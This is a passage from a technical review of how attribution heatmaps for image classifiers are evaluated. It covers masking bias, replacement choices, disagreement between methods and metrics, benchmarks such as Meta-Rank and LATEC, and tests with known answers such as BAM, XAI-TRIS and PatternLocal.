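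The same bias may affect deletion without retraining. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' method has a coarse version and a finer one that combines two layers. On the brain scans, the finer maps scored slightly better in insertion but worse in deletion, where lower is better (0.510 against 0.453 for the coarse maps). Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that deletion guided by a finer map removes scattered pixels, which degrades the image less than removing a solid block.

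### Leaving patches out

Transformers process images as patches, so a program can remove part of an image by blocking all attention to a patch instead of painting over it. This is called attention masking. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which computes SHAP values for a model that answers questions about images, uses attention masking instead of black or grey patches, blur or average values, because a black patch, for example, still gives the model something to process. It also avoids filling the gap with generated content, because the result would depend on the generator.

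Jain and colleagues found that transformers allow a more natural form of removal and make debugging more reliable. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples using partly masked photographs. Transformers that discarded the masked patches still classified these photographs correctly, while ResNet-50, a convolutional network, gave plausible but wrong answers. The examples were selected, and the two kinds of network differ in other ways, so this comparison illustrates the problem but does not measure it.

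Discarding patches does not guarantee a neutral result. A transformer trained only on complete images has never had to work with half of one. Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on intact images:

$$\text{bias} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\Vert\, p) = \sum_c q_c \ln \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

where $q_c$ is the frequency of class $c$ after random masking and $p_c$ its frequency before. If a classifier calls half the intact scans healthy but 80% of the masked ones, the bias is $0.8 \ln 1.6 + 0.2 \ln 0.4 \approx 0.19$. The measure is 0 if the frequencies stay the same, even if masking has changed many individual diagnoses in opposite directions.

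Their remedy, MCal, leaves the classifier unchanged and corrects its raw scores $z$ with a linear formula, $Wz + b$. For two classes, $W$ and $b$ contain only six numbers, which are fitted to make the corrected prediction for a masked image match the original prediction for the complete one. Ideally, each amount of masking gets its own correction. On medical images, text and tables, MCal often left less bias than retraining or attention masking, although retraining was best on the brain scans. LIME and SHAP maps for the brain scans also improved on a test of whether the highest-ranked features alone preserve the model's prediction. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that the bias is often superficial.

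After the correction, the heatmap describes the classifier and the correction together, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to explain the original classifier. The training target is also questionable, because random masks sometimes hide the tumour and MCal is still trained to reproduce the prediction "tumour" in those cases. MCal can restore the usual frequency of each diagnosis, but its only input is the class scores, so it cannot distinguish a mask that covered the tumour from one that covered the background.

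### Four replacements on breast scans

Poolpol and colleagues tested how much the replacement for removed pixels matters. They used 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts, each labelled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. Of these, 792 were for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. Their vision transformer processes each scan slice by slice and then combines the slices.

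They removed patches in steps of 5% and replaced them in four ways: with "black", a value far below any intensity in the test scans; with "white", a value far above any; with the lowest intensity in the scan itself; and with attention masking. The table gives the areas under the deletion curves, averaged over the three classes, and lower is better. Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR all combine attention weights with gradients of the class score.

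| Method | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method scored 0.346 and a random order scored 0.355, and their 95% confidence intervals overlapped. HiResCAM was slightly worse than random. With attention masking, every method in the table clearly beat the random order. Someone who used only black patches could have concluded that none of the heatmaps contained useful information about this classifier.

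Poolpol and colleagues blame out-of-distribution artefacts. All the scores under black masking are close to one third, which fits that explanation. If a few black patches made the classifier give much the same output for every scan, wherever the patches were, an average over three classes would be near one third. When patches were removed in random order, the classifier stayed confident for longer under attention masking than under black masking, as expected if the removal itself does little damage.

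The ranking also changed with the replacement. Gradient Attention Rollout came first with black patches, Grad-CAM came first with white patches and with the lowest intensity, and the two tied under attention masking. Their confidence intervals overlapped every time, so we can't tell from these data which is better. But a researcher could make either one rank first by choosing the replacement.

Other choices in the protocol had similar effects. The results below all use attention masking. In the insertion test, Grad-CAM scored 0.637, Gradient Attention Rollout 0.621, HiResCAM 0.583 and a random order 0.505. Grad-SAM clearly beat the random order in deletion but only barely in insertion, where it scored 0.525. When only the first 30% of the deletion steps counted, Gradient Attention Rollout moved ahead of Grad-CAM, at 0.110 against 0.117. For GMAR, the paper gives a deletion score of 0.412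 in one table and 0.445 in another, without explaining the difference.

Grad-CAM also had an advantage over methods that ignore the class, such as attention rollout and last-layer attention, because it uses the gradient of the same class score that the test tracks. To make the comparison fairer, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the gradient methods' maps over all three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, behind attention rollout (0.413) and last-layer attention (0.407). Part of its lead had therefore come from using the gradient of the tested class, but the averaged versions also used the absolute values of gradients, so the class may not account for the whole change.

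How the maps looked did not predict their scores well. On one malignant scan, every class-specific method highlighted the lesion, but their overall scores differed widely. On a scan without a lesion, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout produced noticeably different maps even though their scores were nearly equal.

The study covers one classifier of moderate accuracy, and the methods may rank differently on a better one. Poolpol and colleagues reply that a faithful map should describe a weak model as accurately as a strong one. This is true of a single map, but it doesn't show that the ranking would hold for other classifiers. They prefer attention masking because it removes a patch completely and separates the methods more clearly. The first reason is stronger, because a biased test can also separate methods clearly, as the random rectangles did on the bird photographs, and nobody knows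 which patches this classifier relied on.

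## Do the methods and the scores agree with one another?

Attribution methods often produce different heatmaps for the same image and model, and their users often notice this. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two of them almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree.

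By disagreement they did not mean different numbers. All but one thought that values from different methods can't be compared directly, since LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP divides up the output. They expected methods to agree on which features matter most, in what order, and whether each counts for or against the prediction. Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the $k$ most important features that two explanations $E_a$ and $E_b$ have in common:

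$$\frac{|\,\mathrm{top}(E_a, k) \cap \mathrm{top}(E_b, k)\,|}{k}$$

Rank agreement also requires a shared feature to have the same position in both rankings. Suppose one method ranks the parts of a cow photograph head, body, grass, and another ranks them body, head, sky. With $k = 3$, feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 0. Two further measures take signs into account, and the last two compare the order of features the user selected.

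The researchers then compared six attribution methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed, whatever the type of model or data. Sarpong and Commey report that the study's median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A rank correlation over all the pixels of a heatmap needs careful interpretation, though, because the order of thousands of dim background pixels counts as much as the order of the bright ones.

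Measuring the overlap of the bright regions avoids this problem. *Rethinking Explainer Trust* (Somani and Prasad, 2025) used nine methods to explain the predictions of one network, a ResNet-50. On Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, the intersection over union between Grad-CAM and LIME maps was often below 0.4. For two regions of equal size, a value of 0.4 means that 57% of each region lies inside the other. Part of the mismatch may arise because LIME colours whole superpixels while Grad-CAM produces smooth blobs.

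### What disagreement between maps means

Two different maps can both be right. For the model with two headlights, five methods gave three different answers, each correct for the question the method was designed to answer. Sarpong and Commey trace such differences to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, the baseline, the path from the baseline to the image, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for passing scores back through the layers. In their view, it usually makes no sense to ask which of two methods is correct before deciding which assumptions to accept. Disagreement is a warning sign mainly when the methods share their assumptions and so should give the same result.

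Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because methods can share the same flaw. In the experiment with the dead zone, seven of the eight methods highlighted a region that could not affect the output, so a majority vote among them would have been wrong. Somani and Prasad treat agreement as a sign of stability because a region highlighted by several different methods is, in their view, probably meaningful. They combined maps from several methods, giving more weight to confident maps that matched the others. On Pascal VOC, the intersection over union with the objects' outlines was 0.78 for the combined map and 0.71 for the best single method. On underwater photographs, the combined map scored 0.55 and Grad-CAM++ scored 0.74. These numbers measure plausibility, because the study was about using heatmaps to outline objects.

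*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that its explanations agree, which lets developers control the amount of disagreement. This would spare users conflicting explanations, but the agreement would come from the training, so it could no longer count as independent support for the maps.

People seem to have no method for resolving these conflicts. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

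### Testing the tests

Metrics could settle disagreements between heatmap methods if the metrics were reliable. Tomsett and colleagues examined their reliability using statistics from psychological testing, where a test must give consistent results to be a good measure of anything, though consistency doesn't guarantee that it measures the right thing.

The researchers trained a small convolutional network on the 32-by-32-pixel photographs of CIFAR-10, and it classified 86% of the test images correctly. For each of 10,000 test images, they made maps with four attribution methods: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, deep Taylor decomposition (which passes relevance backwards through the layers) and DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks. They used an edge detector as a control, as in the scrambling tests. They scored all the maps with faithfulness correlation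 and with the area over the perturbation curve. For the second score, they removed up to 100 pixels, starting either with the most important or with the least important. A good map gives a large area when the most important pixels are removed first and a small area when the least important are removed first.

One of their statistics, Krippendorff's alpha, shows whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order on every image:

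$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give 0. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The table shows the results after 100 removals for two ways of replacing the removed pixels. Faithfulness correlation always uses single pixels.

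| Metric | Average colour, with edge detector | Random colours, with edge detector | Average colour, without | Random colours, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Most important first | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least important first | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Even at the highest value, 0.48, the rankings of the methods differed between images 52% as much as random rankings would. Part of that consistency came from the edge detector, which regularly ranked low in this test. The method with the best average score may therefore produce a worse map than other methods for a given image.

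A metric can have a low alpha without being at fault, because one method may really work better on frogs and another on ships. The researchers therefore also checked whether two metrics give high scores to the same maps. For each method, they computed the rank correlation between the two metrics' scores over all the images. For faithfulness correlation and removal of the most important pixels first, this correlation ranged from 0.00 for DeepSHAP to 0.34 for the plain gradient.

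The correlation between scores from the two removal orders ranged from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for DeepSHAP. A high score is good in one order and bad in the other, so unless the researchers reversed one of the scores, which they don't mention, a positive correlation means that maps that did well in one test tended to do badly in the other. A likely reason is that the network's confidence falls quickly on some images whichever pixels are removed. The scores of different methods also rose and fell together across images when the most important pixels were removed first, with average correlations of 0.47 to 0.67 excluding the edge detector. Part of each score therefore seems to depend on the photograph and the network, regardless of the map.

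The average scores conflicted too. When the most important pixels were removed first, the gradient multiplied by the input scored best with one way of replacing pixels, and DeepSHAP scored best with the other. When the least important pixels were removed first, the edge detector scored best and the gradient multiplied by the input scored worst. An edge detector gives low values to large areas of even colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little that the network needs. Tomsett and colleagues studied only one network and present their results as an illustration of what can go wrong.

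### Changing the network or the photographs

Two benchmarks from 2024 tested whether rankings of methods carry over to other networks and datasets. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared eight methods on 26 combinations of network, dataset and removal order. Its benchmark, Meta-Rank, includes six convolutional networks and four datasets, covering satellite images, food, places and general photographs (ImageNet).

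They called a rank correlation above 0.8 strong. With eight methods this is a demanding standard. If one method drops from first place to fifth and four others move up by one, the correlation is

$$1 - \frac{6\,(4^2 + 4 \times 1^2)}{8\,(8^2 - 1)} \approx 0.76$$

and no longer counts as strong. When only the network changed, 2 of 18 comparisons were strong. When only the dataset changed, 5 of 18 were. None of the nine comparisons between the two removal orders was strong. The ROAD test, which fills removed pixels less conspicuously in order to make the two orders agree, did no better on the four combinations the researchers tried.

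Within one training run, however, the rankings hardly changed. In the example given, the order after 200 rounds of training differed only slightly from the order after 100. This suggests that the rankings are not random, and that much of the variation comes from the network, the data and the direction of the test. But the networks at successive stages of one training run are very similar, so we would expect similar results.

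To produce an overall ranking anyway, Duan and colleagues counted how often each method beat each other one. If method $p$ beats method $q$ in a share $P$ of the combinations, the difference between their scores should be

$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \log \frac{P}{1 - P}$$

The gradient multiplied by the input came first with a score of 2.32, followed by Integrated Gradients with 2.07. If the scores use natural logarithms, the first method beats the second about 56% of the time, so the overall ranking is a poor guide to which of them will do better in a particular setting. Deconvolution, an older method that passes signals backwards through the network, came last with −3.97.

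The other benchmark, LATEC, also varied the metrics. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) tested 17 methods with 20 metrics on photographs, 3D scans and point clouds, which represent objects as points in space. Eleven of the metrics are meant to measure faithfulness, six measure how stable a map is under small changes, and three measure how simple it is.

The researchers tested whether metrics for the same quality give a method more similar ranks than chance would, using a statistical test that random ranks would pass about 10% of the time. On images, the ranks passed in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, the gradient multiplied by the input, ScoreCAM and DeepLIFT, but in a large majority for KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT SHAP and Expected Gradients (a relative of Integrated Gradients that uses many baselines). The metrics disagreed by roughly the same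 amount for every network and dataset.

Yet in the LATEC study, Klein and colleagues found that a method's ranking usually carries over between networks and datasets, except for LRP and for Grad-CAM and its relatives. This does not necessarily contradict Meta-Rank, because the two studies compared different things. LATEC used median scores over images and ranked a wider range of methods, while Meta-Rank compared single deletion tests and set a high bar for agreement. Averaging over many tests can produce a stable ranking even if each test is erratic. LATEC's rankings did change considerably between photographs, scans and point clouds.

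Expected Gradients was consistently among the best methods for faithfulness and stability. The benchmark only compares methods with one another, as its makers acknowledge, so even the best-scoring method could be inaccurate. The three simplicity metrics almost always agreed, but their agreement is unconvincing because they share an assumption that few viewers would accept. All three treat each pixel separately and give better scores to maps that mark few pixels, so they rated the compact blobs of Grad-CAM as more complex than scattered dots.

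### Transformers and convolutional networks

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark that extends the comparison to newer architectures. It applied 13 methods to one convolutional network and seven transformers or convolutional-transformer hybrids, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs for each network. Two of the methods use attention weights and worked on only one of the networks.

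The researchers tested localisation with the pointing game, which checks whether a heatmap's brightest point falls inside a box around the object. The average rank correlation between two networks' orderings of the methods was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48), where shuffled rankings would give about 0. How well a method does on a convolutional network is therefore only a weak guide to how well it will do on a transformer. Grad-CAM's brightest point was inside the box for 98% of the images on ResNet-50 and for all of them on the transformer Swin-B. On EfficientViT-B2, which uses a form of attention that needs less computation, it was inside for 55%, below the 61% for random points.

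The order changed again when the researchers replaced the boxes with exact outlines and measured the share of the map's brightness inside them. Grad-CAM, which had scored perfectly on Swin-B with the boxes, now scored 0.51, and no method exceeded 0.60 on any network. VarGrad, one of the SmoothGrad variants that did well in ROAR, matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. Both scores measure plausibility, so neither establishes that a method became less faithful on EfficientViT.

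Average faithfulness correlations lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and a test found no consistent differences between methods across the eight networks ($p = 0.57$). Nishankar and colleagues conclude that the metric, used in this way, cannot distinguish strong methods from weak ones. The metric's settings may explain much of this, because each comparison changed only 224 of the image's 50,176 pixels (less than 0.5%) and each image had only 20 comparisons. A correlation computed from 20 pairs of unrelated numbers has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{19} \approx 0.23$, and the scores of individual images varied by a similar amount, 0.22 to 0.25.

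The researchers also took the absolute value of every map before scoring it. If a map correctly marked some pixels as evidence against the class, this step turned them into evidence for it. The altered map then implies that removing those pixels lowers the class score, when removing them raises it. The near-zero correlations therefore apply to one protocol and are weak evidence of how faithful the 13 methods are. The networks differed in both size and design, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

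### A reversal without any noise

Better settings would reduce some of these conflicts, but others would remain even with perfect measurements. Suppose an image with several regions has a class score of 1, and one heatmap ranks region A highest while another ranks region B highest.

| Region marked as most important | Score with only this region kept | Score with only this region deleted |
|---|---|---|
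| A | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Sufficiency measures how much the classifier's score drops when only the marked region remains, and a smaller drop is better. The drops are $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$ for heatmap A and $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$ for heatmap B, so A does better. Comprehensiveness measures the drop when the marked region is deleted, and a larger drop is better. The drops are 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B, so B does better.

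An ordinary classifier could behave like this. Region A might be a bird's head, which is fairly convincing alone but unnecessary when the wings and tail are visible. Region B might be the body, which means little alone but connects the other parts. Combining the two scores still requires choosing how to weight them. If sufficiency has weight $w$ and comprehensiveness has weight $1 - w$, the first heatmap scores higher when $0.3w > 0.4(1 - w)$, or when $w$ is above 4/7. With equal weights, the second heatmap scores higher.

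Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that such reversals occur because faithfulness is incompletely specified. Testers can judge whether an explanation is accurate only if they know what it means, and a heatmap can be read in several ways. A bright region can mean that the output depends on the region, that the region is enough to produce the output, or that the score would fall by a certain amount without it.

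Their framework divides a metric into three components:

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e) = \mathcal A_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\,\ell(\omega; s)\,\big]$$

The distribution $\nu$ determines which altered inputs $\omega$ the tester compares with the original, the rule $\ell$ determines how to judge the model's score $s$ in each comparison, and the operation $\mathcal A$ combines the judgements into one number for the explanation $e$. The area over the perturbation curve removes more and more of the top-ranked pixels, measures how far the score has fallen after each removal, and averages the results. Infidelity uses random changes that do not depend on the map, and measures how far the predicted fall in the score is from the actual one. Faithfulness correlation measures the correlation between predicted and actual falls, so it ignores their overall size.

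The researchers rewrote eight metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. They also built a model with four features for which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different one of three explanations best. The scores in that example are exact, so more data or a better estimate would not make the metrics agree. The framework does not cover tests that retrain the model, such as ROAR.

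### Noise, several questions or no clear question

Metrics could disagree because they are noisy measures of one quantity. The faithfulness correlations in the 2026 benchmark are consistent with this, as is the alpha in the CIFAR-10 study, which rose from 0.29 to 0.48 as removals increased from 20 to 100. But random error should nearly vanish in an average over 10,000 images, and the two removal orders still ranked the methods in opposite ways. Systematic error can remain after averaging. In the breast MRI study, the choice of replacement decided which method came first, and a replacement that confuses the classifier is a poor way to measure its behavior on ordinary scans, if that is the aim. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of replacement can be either a measurement problem or part of the question being asked.

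The A and B example supports a different view, that metrics measure different and equally legitimate things. A deletion test checks whether a prediction would survive the loss of a region, while a test that keeps only that region checks whether it is enough on its own. But this view can excuse too much, because a test that gives an edge detector the best score may be clearly defined and still be useless for finding out what a model depends on. A metric is legitimate only for a particular purpose, which its users have to state.

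Shanklin and colleagues test this on the notices that American lenders must send to applicants they reject. In one of their examples, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the joint factors, so a notice with two reasons names the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either joint factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason in the notice. The notice is therefore correct if its purpose is to divide responsibility for the score, but it leaves out the most useful reasons if its purpose is to help applicants find errors in their records. The law does not specify which purpose applies, and the researchers leave the question open.

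The least charitable view is that the field has not defined its problem. Haufe and colleagues, who showed that common methods highlight features that carry no information about the label, argue that researchers should state formally what an explanation is for before they develop methods and metrics. Their complaint that researchers seldom say which question they are asking is compatible with the view that there are several legitimate questions. Of the three views, that one best explains why exact scores can conflict. But the complaint is hard to dispute as a description of current practice, because benchmarks routinely average metrics that test different claims and call the result faithfulness.

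### Toolkits and reviews

Software libraries have made the metrics easier to use. Quantus offers 27 metrics for faithfulness, stability, localisation, simplicity and two other qualities, and OpenXAI offers 11 for faithfulness and stability. One of OpenXAI's tests adds random noise to the features with the highest attributions and measures how much the prediction changes. The libraries standardise the code and supply default settings, so researchers who make the same choices can run the same test.

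Toolkits such as Quantus do not standardise the choice of replacements, datasets and thresholds. Nishankar and colleagues note that studies still report conflicting findings even with Quantus available, because they make these choices differently. Their own benchmark used Quantus but cut the number of comparisons for faithfulness correlation from the default 100 to 20 to save computing time.

Reviews of the literature have found no consensus either. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) systematically searched for automatic ways of evaluating explanations, identified 362 relevant publications and sorted the metrics into 41 groups by how they work. They also list about 30 earlier reviews, one of which counted 86 metrics in 17 toolkits. The reviews differ on which qualities a good explanation should have. OpenXAI has two, Quantus has six and one widely used scheme has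 twelve, while *Unifying VXAI* proposes seven, with plausibility and faithfulness listed separately.

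## Can tests with a known right answer show which methods work?

These tests can show that an attribution method fails, but the best-performing method changes from one test to the next. The tester builds the images or the model to know in advance which region the predictions depend on, then checks whether the heatmap marks it. The VGG16 network with a dead zone was a test that altered the model. Most others alter the data and train an ordinary network on it, so the tester also has to establish what the network has learned.

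### Labels that only an artefact can predict

Suppose a cancer centre stamps the time on its X-rays and a general hospital doesn't. A classifier trained on both collections might use the stamp or the tumours, and high accuracy is compatible with either. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, avoid this ambiguity by making the original content useless. They keep the label of each image with probability $r$, flip it otherwise, and then add an artefact that depends on the new label. A two-class network that ignores the artefact has an expected accuracy of at most

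$$\max(r,\, 1 - r)$$

At $r = 0.5$, such a network can do no better than chance. The probability that it classifies at least 95% of 200 test photographs correctly is below 1 in $10^{43}$, so a network that accurate must be using the artefact.

The photographs showed pairs of similar bird species. The artefact was a blurred border, a darkened centre, a strip of shifted colours, a strip of noise or a watermark with a file number. Only one of the two classes received it. The right region includes every place where the artefact could appear, even on images without one, because a network can also base its answer on the absence of a watermark. The score is the share of the total attribution inside this region $F$:

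$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

where $s_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$. It should be close to 100% however large the region is.

Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. On those 70, none of the five methods (plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently placed close to 100% of its attribution in the correct regions. SHAP did best, averaging 69% in regions that covered 40% of the image, where a random map would average 40%. The methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when it was absent. LIME, for example, can cover a watermark and measure how the score changes, but it cannot add a missing one by covering something else. SHAP also found large watermarks more easily than small ones, although people need most help with artefacts they can hardly see.

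The target of 100% may be too strict for some of these artefacts. Zhou and colleagues argue that pixels outside the region cannot contribute to the high accuracy. Those pixels carry no information about the new label on their own, but a network may need them to tell a darkened centre from a photograph that was dark to begin with. They would then be a suppressor variable, and a faithful map could mark them. A network can detect a printed watermark without this comparison, so the results for watermarks are easier to interpret.

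### Objects that one network needs and another ignores

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) compares two networks instead of specifying a correct heatmap for one. Its benchmark, BAM, has 100,000 images made by pasting objects from ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. One network learned to name the object and the other to name the scene.

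They then checked what each network needed. When the objects were taken out and the original scenes left intact, the object network's accuracy fell to 9.7%, which is guessing, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. When grey replaced the scenes, the scene network fell to 9.8% and the object network still exceeded 90%. A good method should therefore give the object much more importance in the first network than in the second:

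$$\text{contrast} = G(f_{\text{object}}) - G(f_{\text{scene}})$$

Here $G$ is the average attribution of the object's pixels, on maps scaled from 0 to 1.

Grad-CAM had the largest contrast of the heatmap methods. The plain gradient had a small contrast, but it and Grad-CAM did best in both of BAM's other tests. One test checked whether the scene network's map was dimmer on a pasted object than on the part of the scene the object covered. The other added a visible dog that the researchers had adjusted until it hardly changed the network's output. Most of the other methods, including Integrated Gradients, marked this dog much more brightly than the scene behind it in over 80% of images.

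Zhou and colleagues object that grey scenes are unlike the training images, so the fall in accuracy may partly reflect damage to the image. They also examined a 2020 dataset of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. A network trained on it was highly accurate when shown only the animal and also when shown only the background, although the dataset's makers had assumed that a correct map would mark only the background. So a cue that perfectly predicts the label does not establish which region a network uses, because the network may have learned another cue that works just as well.

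Two later designs use computer-generated pictures. In CLEVR-XAI, by Arras, Osman and Samek (2022), a network answers a question about a scene of simple solids, such as what colour the small cylinder is. The heatmap is supposed to highlight the object the question is about. This standard is open to dispute, because the network may have to use the other cylinders to decide which one is small. FunnyBirds, by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), uses cartoon birds made of separate parts. A tester can redraw a bird without its beak, leaving no black patch in its place, and measure the change in the class score. This directly measures how much the network depends on the beak.

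### Small shapes on smoothed noise

XAI-TRIS, which Clark, Wilming and Haufe published in 2024, was designed to include suppressor variables. Each image contains a T or an L made of four blocks, or both, on a background of noise. In most of the tasks, the image is a weighted sum:

$$x = \alpha\, a + (1 - \alpha)\, G\eta$$

where $a$ is the shape, $\eta$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shape, and $G$ either leaves the noise alone or smooths it. Without smoothing, the pixels next to the shape reveal nothing about the noise underneath it. With smoothing they do, so a network can use them to cancel that noise. The benchmark counts only the pixels of the shapes as correct. Its makers found that common attribution methods didn't mark the shapes consistently and sometimes did worse than an edge detector.

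If correlated noise causes the problem, removing the correlations might help. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tested this with whitening, a linear transformation that makes the pixels uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. They applied five whitening or related transformations to images of 8 by 8 pixels, trained new networks on the transformed images, and compared 16 attribution methods. One of their two metrics was the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the brightness on a map would have to move to match the right answer.

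Three of the transformations brought the average scores almost up to the level for unsmoothed noise. The other two, Cholesky whitening and partial regression, helped less. The paper shows these scores only in plots. The improvement was inconsistent across methods, and for one of the three best transformations, the paper describes the overall gain in earth mover's distance across all 16 methods as slight.

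A calculation with two features gives a different ranking. Let the label $z$ be 1 or −1, and let

$$x_1 = z + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2$$

where both noises have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Only $x_1$ contains the label. Of the five transformations, only partial regression, one of the two weaker ones on images, reduces the best classifier's weight on the second feature to zero. It does so by replacing $x_1$ with a multiple of $x_1 - 0.8x_2$, which lowers the noise variance from 1 to $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$ relative to the same signal. The classifier then needs nothing else.

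The map gives the second feature no importance, but editing $x_2$ in the original image would still change the score, because $x_2$ is part of the new first feature. Whitening has moved the cancellation into a preprocessing step that the heatmap doesn't cover. This method also requires a new network, so it cannot explain a classifier that is already in use.

### Correcting the map afterwards

PatternLocal leaves the classifier as it is. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, start from a local linear approximation with weights $w$, such as LIME produces. They then compute how each feature varies together with the output of that approximation, $\tilde y = w^\top x$, over the training images, with more weight on images similar to the one being explained:

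$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, \tilde y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y) + \lambda}$$

The constant $\lambda$ keeps the estimate stable. This extends the Pattern method for linear models, which gives suppressors zero importance.

Their example has two signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a disturbance $d$, all independent. The label is the sign of $s_1s_2$, and the features are

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d$$

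The function $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$ recovers $s_1s_2$ exactly. At the point $(2, 1, 0)$ its gradient is $(1, 2, 1)$, so a gradient map gives $x_3$ as much importance as $x_1$. Apart from a constant, the linear approximation is $x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3 = s_1 + 2s_2$. The disturbance cancels out, so $x_3$ has no covariance with the output and PatternLocal gives it zero importance. This calculation uses covariances over the whole dataset. Giving nearby images more weight changes the covariances, so the result is exactly zero only for a very wide neighbourhood.

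On XAI-TRIS images of 64 by 64 pixels, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods on two tasks, one in which the class depended on a combination of both shapes and one in which the shapes moved and rotated. But with moving shapes on smoothed noise, plain edge detectors did as well or better. PatternLocal also benefited from tuning. For each test condition, an automatic search tried 200 configurations and kept the one whose maps came closest to the known answer on separate validation images. LIME had only one parameter to tune, and the plain gradient had none. Tuning this way isn't possible with a real classifier, because there is no known answer to compare the maps with.

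A second benchmark used brain scans with three to five artificial lesions per image. The classifier had to tell compact lesions from irregular ones. The table shows the earth mover's distance and the share of importance outside the lesions, for whole maps and for only the parts with values above 0.9. Lower values are better for both measures.

| Method | Distance, whole map | Distance, above 0.9 | Share outside, whole map (%) | Share outside, above 0.9 (%) |
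|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 97 | 83 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 97 | 98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 89 | 54 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.102 | 0.158 | 90 | 55 |
| Laplace edge detector | 0.131 | 0.185 | 96 | 100 |

PatternLocal came eighth of nine methods by distance on whole maps, ahead of only LIME, but first when only the brightest parts counted. Gjølbye and colleagues reasonably consider the restricted comparison more realistic, since people often look only at the most important regions. Even in that comparison, 83% of PatternLocal's importance lay outside the lesions, compared with 54% for Integrated Gradients, whose results varied greatly between scans. Part of PatternLocal's error comes from its use of superpixels, which can't follow the outline of a lesion. PatternLocal clearly improves on LIME in the brightest regions, but whether it beats Integrated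 Gradients depends on the metric.

### A watermark that lights up anyway

Finding a planted cue is weak evidence for a method if the method would also have marked the cue in a network that never learned it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with a translucent watermark on photographs of cats and dogs. In one training set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In a second, half of each did, and a third had no watermarks.

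The networks trained on the first set did learn to use the watermark. The probability that they would rate a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph was 0.92 on similar data, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. The researchers then made heatmaps for the same test photographs with and without the watermark and computed

$$\text{relative importance} = \frac{\text{average importance in the watermark's area}}{\text{average importance in the whole image}}$$

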